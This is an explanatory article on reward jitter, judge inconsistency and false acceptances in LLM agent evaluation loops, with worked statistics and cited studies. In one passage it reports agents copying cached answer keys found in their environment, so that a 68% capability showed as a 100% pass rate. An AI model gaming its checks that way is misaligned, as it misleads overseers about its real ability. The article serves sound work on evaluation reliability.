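# Reward jitter and evaluator stability in LLM agent loops

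## The parts of an agent loop and the three sources of noise

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM) works through a task in steps, usually with tools such as a file editor or a search function. Many of these agents now run in loops. The agent produces a result, an evaluator gives it a score or a pass/fail verdict, and the loop uses that score to decide whether to keep the result, discard it or retry. Loops are attractive because nobody has to read the intermediate results, but any error in the score directly affects the decision.

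Reward jitter is one such error, in which the evaluator gives different scores when it scores the same output more than once under the same instructions. "Reward" is a reinforcement learning term for the number that a system learns to raise. "Reward jitter" appears to be a descriptive phrase, not an established term. When discussing the effect, researchers use "self-inconsistency" and "intra-rater reliability", as in *Rating Roulette* (2025), or "intra-judge consistency", as in Yagubyan's *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026).

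### A loop that reviews contracts

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes loops that ran in production for several months, most of them on legal and commercial documents. In one family of these loops, an agent reads a contract clause, reports whether it breaks a policy, quotes the offending words and gives a reason. A human reviewer has already judged the same clause, highlighted a passage and written a reason. A program compares the two yes/no decisions and measures how much the quoted words overlap with the highlighted passage. An LLM then checks whether the agent's reason means the same as the reviewer's.

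The agent is the actor in this loop, and the evaluator consists of the programs and the LLM that check its work. An LLM used this way is called an LLM judge. *LLMs-as-Judges*, a survey by Li, Dong and colleagues (2024), lists a result, an explanation and feedback among a judge's outputs. Agent loops use the feedback heavily.

When cases fail, one LLM in Wahi's system diagnoses the failures and another drafts an edit to the agent's instructions. Mechanical checks examine the draft, and then a further LLM grades it. A rejection goes back to the drafting model with the reason attached, for at most three attempts, after which the loop gives up and restores the last good instructions. If the draft gets through, the loop applies it, runs the agent on its training cases again, and retains the edit if the pass rate is at least as high as before. (A tie is enough, so an edit that does nothing measurable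 can stay.)

### What the loop does with a score

Wahi's system already puts scores to two uses, retrying and choosing between versions, and other systems put them to a third, training.

Retrying happens within a single task. When the evaluator rejects an output, the actor tries again with a new or revised one. *Define outcomes*, from Anthropic's documentation, describes a commercial version: the user writes a rubric, a separate grader checks the work against it, and the grader's explanation goes back to the agent for the next iteration. A command in Anthropic's *Getting started with loops* works similarly. Each time the agent tries to stop, an evaluator model checks a condition and sends the agent back to work if the condition isn't met. The loop ends when the condition holds or the agent reaches a turn limit.

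To choose between versions of the agent, the loop holds a current prompt or program, the incumbent, and a proposer suggests a replacement, the candidate. ZayxShawn (2026), in *PACE*, studies the simplest form, in which the loop keeps an edit to an agent's standing instructions whenever the agent's score on 40 test problems goes up. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, find the same keep-if-better step in systems that rewrite memories, tools and whole programs.

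In training, the score changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it produces. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran versions of this for three rounds. In each round, a model answered mathematics problems, a filter selected the acceptable answers, and the model trained on them. Reinforcement learning uses the score more directly, to make high-scoring outputs more likely. In *RLAR*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) say that aligning language models this way depends critically on the quality of the reward.

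A wrong score does more lasting harm in some of these uses than in others. In a retry, it spoils one piece of work. A wrongly kept prompt edit affects every later task, but someone can still read the prompt and delete the edit. A wrong reward in training changes the model's weights along with thousands of right ones, and nobody can isolate its effect afterwards, so the practical remedy is to return to an earlier copy of the model.

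### True quality, bias and jitter

Write S for the score of an output, and split it as

S = Q + B + e

where Q is the true quality of the output, B is the evaluator's bias on it, and e is the jitter. More exactly, Q + B is the average that the score would approach if the evaluator scored the output endlessly, and e is whatever a single scoring adds to or subtracts from that average. So e averages out to zero by definition. B need not be the same for every output: a judge that likes confident prose has a large B on confident summaries and perhaps none on cautious ones.

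Suppose a contract summary is truly worth 6 out of 10, and the judge overrates it by 1.5 on average. Three scorings might give 7.2, 7.9 and 7.4, which average 7.5. The spread shows the jitter, but an unbiased judge with the same jitter could give exactly those scores to a summary truly worth 7.5. We therefore can't detect the bias from these scores, or from more scores of the same kind.

Averaging repeated scores reduces their scatter but not the evaluator's bias, B. If single scores have a standard deviation of σ around their average, the mean of n independent re-scorings has an expected squared error of B² + σ²/n. With B at 1.5 points and σ at 0.4, increasing n from 1 to 100 reduces the typical error (the square root of that sum) only from 1.55 points to 1.50.

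*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, compared 11 LLM judges at two settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words. Temperature accounted for a large part of the variation between repeated scores, but it changed the judges' average severity by no more than 9 points on a 1,000-point scale. The audit notes that repeating the scoring makes an estimate more precise without removing its bias.

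Measuring B requires something outside the evaluator. A second judge helps a little. *CyclicJudge* (2026) compares several judges and estimates each one's offset, the amount by which it scores higher or lower than the rest. On MT-Bench, a set of test conversations, differences in offset made up more than 94% of the variance in benchmark scores under the default set-up. Re-scoring with one judge would not have revealed these differences. But comparing judges shows only that their biases differ, so a bias they all share stays hidden. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) therefore measures separately whether a judge gives a response the same score three times and whether those scores agree with human ratings that the judge never received.

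Human ratings only estimate Q, and often there are few of them. In the code-quality loop that Wahi also ran, senior engineers scored 15 of the 54 code directories, and a model tuned to their scores labelled the other 39. An estimate of B on those 39 therefore measures how far one model's judgments differ from another's.

Many evaluators return a pass or fail verdict instead of a number, and they can make two kinds of error. A false acceptance is a passing verdict on a bad output, and the reward it brings is a false reward. A false rejection is a failing verdict on a good output. Bias or jitter can cause either error. If outputs truly worth less than 7 are bad, the earlier summary worth 6 should fail. With a pass mark of 7, it passes on all three scorings, and B alone causes the false acceptance. With a pass mark of 7.5, it passes on the score of 7.9 and fails on the other two, so the verdict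 depends on which scoring the loop gets.

The decomposition also works when the score is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. If an output passes three scorings out of ten, the loop's owner learns that it passes about 30% of the time. But the owner can't tell from these scores whether it is a bad output that passes too often or a good one that fails too often.

Wahi's loops produced both false acceptances and false rejections without jitter. In one case, agents copied from cached answer keys they found in their environment, which gave a pass rate of 100% when their true capability was 68%. Each copied answer matched the key, so the false acceptance was in the judgment of the agents' ability. The false rejections came from the overlap check, which required the agent's quotation and the reviewer's highlighted passage to share at least half of their combined words. If a reviewer highlights 40 words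 and the agent quotes only the 18 that matter, the overlap is 18/40, or 0.45, and a correct quotation fails. The same quotation will fail on every re-run because the check is deterministic. Anthropic reports a similar case from its own evaluations, where an agent "failed" a task as written after finding a better solution for the user.

### Three sources of noise

An agent's pass rate on the same test suite will often differ from one day to the next. This variation has several sources that need different remedies, though people tend to call all of it "noise in the eval".

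The evaluator may give the same output different scores, which is jitter. The actor may also produce a different output, since language models normally pick their words partly at random. Finally, the test set is a small sample of the tasks of interest, and an equally good sample would have given a different pass rate. Rerunning the same test set does not reveal this third source of noise, because the questions have not changed.

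Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls variation in the actor's answers "prediction noise" and variation from the choice of questions "data noise". In his example of data noise, model A gets 50 of 100 true/false questions right and model B gets 52. Even if both models would repeat every answer exactly, the number of right answers has a standard deviation of 5 across samples of 100 questions, so a lead of 2 is very little evidence that B is better.

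Wang's total variance is the sum of these two parts. An evaluator with jitter adds a third. For an average over N questions, with K independent answers to each and R independent scorings of each answer, the variance is

(D + A/K + J/(K × R)) / N

where D is the variance between questions, A the variance between the actor's answers to one question, and J the variance between scorings of one answer. Re-scoring shrinks only the J term. Fresh answers shrink A and J, and only more questions shrink D.

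In an invented example, an agent passes 60% of cases, so the three variances total 0.24, with D at 0.15, A at 0.06 and J at 0.03. On 40 questions, with one answer and one scoring each, the pass rate has a standard error of 7.7 points. Removing all the jitter would lower that to 7.2, averaging over unlimited fresh answers would lower it to 6.1, and using 400 questions would lower it to 2.4. Which change helps most can differ when a loop compares two versions on the same questions, because both tend to fail the same questions and much of D cancels. In such paired comparisons between models, Wang typically found more prediction noise than data noise.

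Measuring jitter separately requires grading the same output more than once. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (Shaik, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) did this for questions about office documents, collecting three sets of responses from each of three AI systems and grading every set three times. The standard deviation of the overall score was 0.15 to 0.18 percentage points when the same responses were re-graded, against 0.25 to 0.45 for new responses. Each score averages 5,414 yes/no verdicts, and each verdict is a majority vote of three judges. A retry loop may act on a single verdict from one judge, so these small deviations don't show that jitter is negligible there.

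Most teams do not separate variation in the agent's output from variation in the judge's grading. Wahi reports that re-running an unchanged suite typically moved the result by at most one case. But several of the suites have 17 cases, so one case changes the score by almost 6 points, which is enough to decide whether an edit is kept. Re-running the whole suite also cannot show whether the agent wrote something different or the judge graded the same output differently.

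Most experiments on loops vary the actor's answers or the test sample and leave the evaluator fixed. ZayxShawn lets the agent answer at random and tests it on 40 problems, but a program compares each answer with the known one. Hu and Tang vary the selection set, whose scores decide what the loop keeps, from 16 to 256 items, and also use deterministic scoring rules. Xu and colleagues tested an untrained model twice on the same 200 mathematics problems, with one answer to each problem per test. It appeared to have learned 6 problems and lost 9. A program marked these answers too, so the difference came from the model's answers.

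Such results carry over quite well to a loop with a jittery judge for one decision at a time. The acceptance rule, which decides whether the candidate replaces the incumbent, uses only the score, so a lucky two points have the same effect whatever their source. Hu and Tang expect random variation specific to each candidate to enlarge the winner's curse, the tendency of the best of several noisy scores to overstate true quality. The analogy is weaker over a whole run, because jitter is drawn afresh at every scoring while the luck of a reused test set persists. A prompt that happens to suit those 16 items will keep suiting them however often the loop checks, so from inside the loop that error looks much more like B than like e.

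### What consistency across retries requires

An evaluator is consistent across retries if, under the same standard, it gives the same output the same verdict at attempt 1 and at attempt 5. Different outputs can score differently. If the agent fixes the quotation after attempt 1 and the score goes up, the evaluator is working correctly. Identical scores for five different drafts would be a reason to worry.

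Scores can jitter without breaking this requirement. The summary that scored 7.2, 7.9 and 7.4 gets a consistent verdict at a pass mark of 5 and an inconsistent one at 7.5. If an output passes with probability p, two independent verdicts on it agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 82% when p is 0.9 and 50% when p is 0.5. Disagreement is therefore most likely for borderline outputs, and a loop that improves a draft step by step will tend to send the evaluator many of them.

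"The same standard" covers more than the rubric. Yagubyan defines a judging trial by the question, the responses, the prompt template and the judge's settings, including the order in which the responses appear. A loop can easily change one of these between attempts. When an edit in Wahi's system repairs some cases and breaks others, the LLM that grades the next draft receives the newly broken cases along with the original ones, because without them it would reject a correct repair. But its verdicts before and after are then based on different cases, so a difference between them is not evidence of jitter. The clean test is to save the output from attempt 1 and submit it again later, with everything else the evaluator receives unchanged.

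## Why the same output gets different scores, and by how much

An easy way to test an evaluator's stability is to have it score the same saved output twice. LLM judges often give different scores. A judge picks its words partly at random, and even with random sampling turned off, rounding in the computation can change its answer. The order of the options, the wording of the prompt or the model behind the provider's interface may also have changed since the last scoring. Evaluators that are ordinary programs can vary for other reasons, such as unreliable tests and time limits.

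### Random word choice

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software running the model draws one. Before the draw, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a judge is about to write its score, and the probability is 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "8". At temperature 1, it writes "8" in 40% of scorings. At temperature 0.5, it writes "8" in 0.4²/(0.6² + 0.4²), or 31%, of scorings. At temperature 0, the software always takes the most likely token, so the judge should always write "7".

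Many judges write an explanation before the verdict, which leaves more room for chance to affect the score. If the explanation happens to open with a complaint about a missing citation, the rest may build on that complaint and lead to a lower score.

*Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) measured how temperature affects numerical scores. A judge scored 30 responses five times at each of three temperatures. The standard deviation of the five scores averaged 0.07 at temperature 0, 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1. The averages of the five scores ranked the responses about equally well at every temperature. But the responses came from three widely separated levels of sycophancy, while a loop usually has to compare slightly different drafts, often on one score each.

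Temperature seems to matter less for some tasks. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), a model marked answers to structured physics questions without seeing a solution, and its average error over 1,151 answers stayed between 0.185 and 0.197 at temperatures from 0 to 0.8. Small changes in individual marks could still have cancelled out in that average.

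Setting the temperature to 0 removes only part of the jitter. Yagubyan repeated the same judging trials at temperatures 1 and 0 and measured how often the verdict flipped. The flip rate fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. At temperature 0, GPT-4.1-mini still changed its verdict on 7 of 29 questions, and on one of them the flip rate was 50%.

### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee the same answer

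Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, gives an extreme example. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

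A language model does many additions for each token, and doing them in a different order slightly changes the resulting probabilities. This usually has no visible effect, but when two tokens are nearly tied, it can change which one is most likely, and every later token then follows from a different text. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows two runs of one model diverging this way. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while in the other, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%.

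Researchers disagree about why the order of additions changes. Yuan and colleagues give the common explanation, that a graphics processor (GPU) splits the work among many threads and the order depends on how the hardware schedules them. Thinking Machines Lab rejects this explanation for LLMs. It points out that a GPU can repeat the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times with bit-for-bit identical results, and that the routines an LLM uses to produce an answer are repeatable in the same way.

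Its own explanation is batching. A server processes requests from many users together, and the fastest way to divide up the additions depends on how many requests are in the batch, which depends on how busy the server is. If every user sent the same requests again in the same batches, everyone would get the same answers. But a single user controls only one request, so the answer can change for reasons that user can't see. Yuan and colleagues' experiments fit this explanation, since they found that changing the batch size alone can alter a response.

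Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". When the lab replaced the calculation routines with versions that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were the same.

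A judge can word its explanation differently and still reach the same verdict, so eighty different texts may contain few different verdicts. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) measured how often verdicts varied on the same item, using four Gemini and Claude judges at temperature 0, each pinned to a fixed model version. The rate ranged from 0.13% for a Claude Haiku model to 5–10% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On close calls it reached about 40%, as expected if rounding mainly decides near-ties. Batching may not be the only cause at temperature 0. The physics paper also lists mixture-of-experts routing, in which a model sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks.

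Anyone who runs a judge on their own hardware can now remove most of this variation. vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for serving models, have modes that make results independent of the batch. According to vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, its mode is still in beta, works on certain NVIDIA, AMD and Intel chips, and may reduce speed. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34.35% for SGLang, compared with 61.5% for Thinking Machines Lab's original version. The slowdown can be larger in training. A reinforcement learning run described in vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* took 2.4 times as long when training and serving had to match to the last bit.

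Both programs also accept a seed, a number that fixes the random draws, so a judge can give the same output the same score each time even at a temperature above 0. The seed doesn't make the score more accurate, because the error from an unlucky draw recurs on every run and becomes part of the bias instead of jitter.

Users of a hosted model don't have these controls. Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o Mini as the judge in *MÖVE*, a benchmark of 39 language models for German public administration. They called the judge through OpenAI's API with temperature 0 and a fixed seed, but its scores still varied from call to call. They note that OpenAI doesn't guarantee identical outputs under these settings.

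### Order, wording and changes of model

Many judges compare two answers and pick the better one, and some favour an answer because of its position, first or second. This preference can produce bias or jitter, depending on how the loop orders the answers. If the incumbent always comes first, a judge that prefers the first position gives it a constant advantage. If the loop shuffles the two before every comparison, the same preference makes the verdict vary at random.

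Prompt wording affects both the score and how well it repeats. In one experiment in *Rating Roulette*, judges rated the same news summaries for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, with a separate prompt for each. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3 repeated their own ratings well on coherence and consistency but poorly on fluency, so low jitter on one criterion is weak evidence of low jitter on another. When judges instead checked whether a summary contradicted its source, adding worked examples or asking for step-by-step reasoning did not make their judgments more repeatable.

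A provider can also update the weights or serving software behind a model name. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) warn in *Reliability without Validity* that such updates are sometimes silent. They ran all their tests within five weeks and describe the results as a snapshot, so they don't estimate how much scores drift as a result. Pinning a dated version keeps the provider from swapping in a newer model, but the hardware and serving software can still change.

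Comparing different judge models gives a rough idea of how much scores could shift when a judge is updated, although a routine update would probably cause a smaller shift. Dalerci and colleagues had several judges score the same 200 outputs for faithfulness to a source text on a scale from 0 to 1. Mistral-Large-3 gave an average of 0.898 and GPT-4o Mini 0.823. If a loop scored its incumbent with GPT-4o Mini and its candidate with Mistral-Large-3, the candidate would appear 0.075 better even if the two were identical. Re-scoring the candidate ten times would not expose the error, because all ten scores would come from Mistral-Large-3.

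### Programs that change their verdicts

A test suite that runs an agent's code may return different verdicts on the same code, whereas a program that compares an answer with a stored key returns the same verdict every time. Programmers call a test "flaky" if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails on unchanged code. Common causes are parallel tasks that finish in a different order, files left over from an earlier test and random test inputs.

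Nondeterministic inference can also cause flaky tests when the software under test contains a language model. In *Investigating Flaky `test_eagle_dp`*, the blogger monishver11 traced an intermittent failure in vLLM's test suite to results that varied with batch size on one type of GPU.

Even rare failures add up when an output has to pass every test. If each of 200 tests independently fails a correct patch once in 1,000 runs, the patch passes the whole suite with probability 0.999²⁰⁰, or 82%, so the loop rejects almost one correct patch in five. False acceptances from flaky tests are usually rarer, because every test that should catch the fault has to wrongly pass in the same run.

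Sometimes the test is sound, but the score changes because the agent's code behaves differently from run to run. A patch with a timing bug that appears in one run out of 20 will pass an accurate test 95% of the time. The loop's owner then needs to fix the patch rather than the test.

Time limits also make scores vary. A program that needs 9 seconds on an idle machine may need 11 on a busy one and miss a 10-second limit. Loops that test many candidates in parallel create this load themselves, so these failures tend to come in groups. Scores that depend on live data can also change, but over a longer period. If an agent reports an exchange rate and the evaluator looks up the current one, an answer that was right at noon may fail in the evening. A repeat test a minute later would miss this change.

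### How to measure repeatability

The simplest measure is exact agreement, the share of outputs that get the same verdict on every run. If a judge grades 100 summaries pass or fail twice, and 80 get the same verdict both times, exact agreement is 80%. The figure falls as the number of runs rises. An output that passes 90% of the time has a 73% chance of getting the same verdict on three runs, but only a 35% chance on ten.

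Exact agreement can also look good by luck. A judge that passes almost everything will usually agree with itself, even if its few failing verdicts are random. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement, which for pass/fail verdicts is how often two verdicts on the same output differ. Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance, which is how often two verdicts drawn at random from the whole pool would differ. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

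If a judge passes 40 of the 100 summaries twice, fails 40 twice and splits on 20, Dₒ is 0.2. Half of the verdicts are passes, so Dₑ is 0.5 and alpha is 0.6. If a more lenient judge passes 80 summaries twice and splits on the other 20, exact agreement is still 80%. But 90% of its verdicts are passes, so Dₑ is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18 and alpha is −0.11. This judge never fails the same summary twice, so its failing verdicts give the loop no information. For scores with an order, such as 1 to 5, alpha can also weight large disagreements more heavily than small ones.

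For numerical scores, researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC). In its simplest form it is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between outputs, as the judge sees them:

ICC = V_between / (V_between + V_within)

If a judge's repeated scores for the same output have a standard deviation of 0.4, V_within is 0.16. On a mixed set of contract summaries whose average scores have a standard deviation of 1.2, V_between is 1.44 and the ICC is 0.90. On late drafts of one summary, whose average scores have a standard deviation of only 0.3, V_between is 0.09 and the ICC drops to 0.36, even though the judge's jitter is the same. A high ICC measured on a varied test set therefore doesn't show that a judge can tell apart the similar drafts that a loop produces.

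The position flip rate measures how sensitive a judge is to the order of the answers. The judge compares the same two answers twice, with their order swapped the second time, and the flip rate is the share of pairs on which its preference changes. (Yagubyan's flip rates, given earlier, come from repeated trials with nothing swapped.) Some position flips are ordinary jitter, so the rate needs comparing with how often the judge changes its preference when the order stays the same.

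### Two studies of MT-Bench that seem to disagree

*Rating Roulette* and *Reliability without Validity* both measured how consistently LLM judges repeat their verdicts on MT-Bench, where the judge picks the better of two conversations or declares a tie, but their results look incompatible. *Rating Roulette* found alphas over three runs of 0.265 for Llama 3.1 70B, 0.507 for a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.563 for Qwen 3 32B. Even Qwen 3, the most consistent of the three, gave the same verdict on all three runs in only 61.3% of cases. *Reliability without Validity*, by Norman and colleagues, reports test-retest values from 0.888 to 0.992 for 17 judges, with an average of 0.944.

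| | *Rating Roulette* | Norman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | 3 open models, run locally | 17 models, reached through providers |
| Temperature | 0.6 | 0 |
| Judge's answer | explanation, then verdict | built-in reasoning off or limited where possible |
| MT-Bench items | 761 | 2,391 |
| Runs per item | 3 | 3 to 5 |

Part of the gap comes from the statistic. Norman and colleagues label the test-retest values as Krippendorff's alpha in their appendix, but the numbers look like plain agreement between pairs of runs. This can be checked against their separate self-consistency score, which is the average share of runs that match the majority verdict. If one of three runs differs from the other two on an item, that item contributes 2/3 to self-consistency but only 1/3 to pairwise agreement, because only one of the three pairs agrees. MiniMax M2.7, which had three runs per item, has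 a self-consistency of 0.943. That implies that one run differed on about 17% of items and that pairwise agreement was 0.886, very close to the reported test-retest value of 0.888. With three possible verdicts and all disagreements counted equally, chance disagreement can't exceed two thirds, so an alpha computed from the same verdicts would be at most about 0.83.

Measuring both studies by pairwise agreement narrows the gap between them but doesn't close it. Qwen 3 32B's results were unanimous on 61.3% of items, which implies a pairwise agreement of at most 74%, compared with 89% for the least consistent judge in Norman and colleagues' study.

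Model size is unlikely to explain the rest. Norman and colleagues tested Qwen 3 8B, a smaller relative of the Qwen model in *Rating Roulette*, and it was the steadiest of their judges, at 0.992. Llama 3.3 70B, which is the same size as *Rating Roulette*'s Llama and only slightly newer, reached 0.954 in their tests. The settings are a more likely cause. Norman and colleagues cite earlier work in which judges gave the same verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 but as little as 70% at temperature 1, and a temperature of 0.6 lies between the two.

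Longer reasoning before the verdict probably adds to the variation, but there is little evidence for this. MiniMax M2.7, one of the models whose reasoning Norman and colleagues left on, was the least steady judge on MT-Bench, but GPT-5.4-mini, with its reasoning off, was only 0.001 steadier. Nobody has run the same judges under both sets of conditions, so we don't know the separate effects of temperature and reasoning.

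The amount of jitter also depends on the task. With the same models and temperature, *Rating Roulette* found alphas of 0.326, 0.628 and 0.788 when the judges only had to say whether a summary contradicted its source, all higher than on MT-Bench. In Norman and colleagues' study, average test-retest agreement was 0.944 on MT-Bench but 0.913 on JudgeBench, a harder set of comparisons in which one answer is objectively correct. A test-retest figure from one benchmark is therefore a poor predictor of the jitter in a particular loop.

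### Judges that repeat themselves but change with the order

On JudgeBench, Qwen 3 8B had the highest test-retest value of the 17 judges, 0.979, and re-running it on unchanged inputs changed only about 2% of its verdicts. When Norman and colleagues swapped the order of the two answers, its verdict changed on 36.7% of items, so almost all of those changes must come from the order. Only one answer in each pair is correct, so at least one of the two verdicts was wrong whenever they differed.

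Other judges show that the two properties can separate in either direction:

| Judge on JudgeBench | Test-retest | Position flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.979 | 36.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.978 | 2.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.896 | 38.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.933 | 10.5% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.878 | 15.6% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was as repeatable as Qwen 3 8B, but swapping the order changed its verdicts about as rarely as re-running it did. MiniMax M2.7 was much less repeatable than Qwen 3 8B, yet fewer than half as many of its verdicts depended on the order. A team that chose a judge on repeatability alone would rank Qwen 3 8B first, despite its sensitivity to order.

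### How jitter compares with the gaps between systems

Jitter matters most when it is as large as the differences a loop has to detect. Dalerci and colleagues estimated the jitter in MÖVE by calling the judge ten times on each of 200 outputs per task. The 95% confidence interval for the average score was between 0.009 and 0.021 wide, depending on the quality being judged. The 39 models' summarization scores ranged from 0.46 to 0.78, so neighbouring models were about 0.008 apart on average. The jitter was small enough for the judge to separate good models from bad ones, but about as large as the average gap between neighbours.

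The intervals in MÖVE describe averages over 200 outputs, and averaging over that many reduces independent jitter by a factor of about 14. A loop often acts on far fewer scores. For a single output, the judge's repeated scores had a standard deviation of 0.043 to 0.054, so a retry loop with a pass mark of 0.80 could not reliably distinguish an output that averages 0.78 from one that averages 0.82.

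Scores for the same output varied two to four times as much between judges as within a single judge, with a standard deviation across three judges of 0.100 to 0.221. Most of that difference was systematic. For example, GPT-4o Mini gave the lowest faithfulness score on 90% of the outputs that Dalerci and colleagues examined for strong disagreement, because it rejected claims that the source text only implied.

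*Pinned and Still Unstable* found a similar pattern in rankings. Of 15 expected results between pairs of systems, 12 held in every re-run of the main judge, but only 8 held with every judge. Between a fifth and three quarters of neighbouring pairs in the rankings were statistically indistinguishable. The limited number of test prompts caused most of that uncertainty, and the judge's jitter made at most one more pair indistinguishable.

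### Variation in the agents themselves

The rounding that makes a judge inconsistent also affects the actor. Yuan and colleagues measured this with four small open models that answered mathematics and programming questions at temperature 0. They ran every test under 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size, and changed nothing else.

With numbers stored in BF16, a common 16-bit format, one reasoning model's accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 set-ups, or a little under three of the competition's 30 problems. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation was 1.04 points. Two models without long reasoning varied less on AIME, with standard deviations of 1.71 and 1.92 points, probably because rounding has fewer chances to change a token in a shorter answer. When Yuan and colleagues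 used 32-bit numbers, the variation on AIME practically disappeared.

None of this is reward jitter, because the models wrote different answers, but it can easily look like progress in a loop. If the loop tests its incumbent on one type of GPU and its candidate on another, the candidate may solve several more problems even though the agent hasn't changed.

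## Retrying until the evaluator accepts

A loop that retries until its output passes can recover from a false rejection, often losing only time, but after a false acceptance it stops and returns the bad output without checking it again. Each extra attempt is therefore another chance for a bad output to pass by luck.

Suppose an actor produces a good output 30% of the time, the evaluator passes 90% of good outputs and 10% of bad ones, and the loop allows up to five attempts. After one attempt, 27% of tasks would have a good output accepted (0.3 × 0.9), 7% would have a bad one accepted (0.7 × 0.1), and 66% would have their output rejected. Of the accepted outputs, 79% (27/34) would be good. The effect of the other four attempts depends on what changes between attempts.

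### Scoring the same output again

Sometimes nothing changes. Programmers re-run a failed test suite in the hope that the failure was a fluke, and an agent can resubmit its work with only a cosmetic edit. Agents certainly repeat themselves in other ways. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Agents via Planning*, tested how well evaluators pick the better of two agent runs. Among the worse runs that involved recovering from an error, the most common fault was the "blind retry", in which the agent repeats a failed step without working out what went wrong. (They planted some of these faults themselves, so the count is a poor guide to how often agents do this unprompted.)

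If f is the chance that a bad output passes a single scoring, and the scorings are independent, the chance that it passes at least one of k scorings is

1 − (1 − f)^k

With f at 10%, this gives 41% for five scorings. Good outputs gain much less because nine in ten already pass the first time.

| Scorings allowed | Bad outputs that pass | Good outputs that pass | Share of accepted outputs that are good |
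|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 90% | 79% |
| 2 | 19% | 99% | 69% |
| 3 | 27% | 99.9% | 61% |
| 5 | 41% | almost 100% | 51% |

If the loop can rescore an output without limit, every output eventually passes, and the share of accepted outputs that are good falls to 30%, the same as with no evaluator. The cause is stopping at the first acceptance, since a majority vote over five scorings would pass fewer than 1% of the bad outputs.

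The 41% is a worst case, because it gives every bad output the same 10% chance of passing each time it is scored. Real errors cluster on particular outputs. If one bad output in ten always passed and the other nine never did, re-scoring would leave the figure at 10%. If one in five passed half the time and the rest never did, it would rise to 19%. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) found strong clustering even across different judges: a third of the 11,015 wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems were each accepted by at least six of eight LLM judges. Repeated verdicts from a single judge probably agree even more. Re-scoring until an output passes therefore mostly lets through borderline outputs, whose verdicts vary the most.

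### Producing a fresh output each time

More often the actor starts again and produces a new output. Write g for the chance that an output is good and t for the chance that the evaluator passes a good one. Any single attempt then passes with probability s = gt + (1 − g)f. Iyengar proves that the chance of ending with a good accepted output after up to N independent attempts is

(gt/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

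The first factor is the share of passing outputs that are good, which doesn't depend on N. The second is the chance that at least one output passes, which approaches 1 as N grows. In the example, s is 0.34, so an output passes within five attempts on 87% of tasks. The accepted output is good on 69% of tasks, up from 27% with one attempt, and bad on 18%, up from 7%.

The share of accepted outputs that are good is still 79%. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) derives the same result for single reasoning steps, provided the check stays the same on every attempt. A loop that lowers its pass mark after several failures breaks that condition, so its later acceptances will contain more errors.

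Whether five attempts are better than one depends on what happens to tasks with no accepted output. If a person takes them over, the single-attempt loop leaves that person 66 tasks in 100 and accepts 7 bad outputs. The five-attempt loop leaves only 13 tasks but accepts 18 bad outputs, and nobody knows which of the accepted outputs are bad.

The errors also compound when each accepted output feeds into the next step. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo et al., 2026) models agents as chains of dependent steps, in which the agent can commit to a wrong step before anyone detects the error. If an agent retries each of ten steps until the evaluator accepts, and 79% of accepted steps are good, all ten are good about 10% of the time.

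### Why hard tasks collect the false acceptances

A loop stops early on the tasks its actor can do and keeps trying on the ones it can't. With the same evaluator and five fresh attempts, the results vary greatly with the actor's ability on the task:

| Chance that an output is good | Tasks ending in a false acceptance: one attempt | Five attempts | Share of accepted outputs that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
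| 60% | 4% | 7% | 7% |
| 30% | 7% | 18% | 21% |
| 5% | 10% | 36% | 68% |
| 0% | 10% | 41% | 100% |

If the actor cannot solve a task, every output that passes is a false acceptance. The chance of at least one in five attempts is 41%, the same as when the evaluator scores a single bad output five times. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) uses Bayes' theorem to prove the more general result that, for a fixed evaluator, the share of passing outputs that are false acceptances rises as the actor's ability falls.

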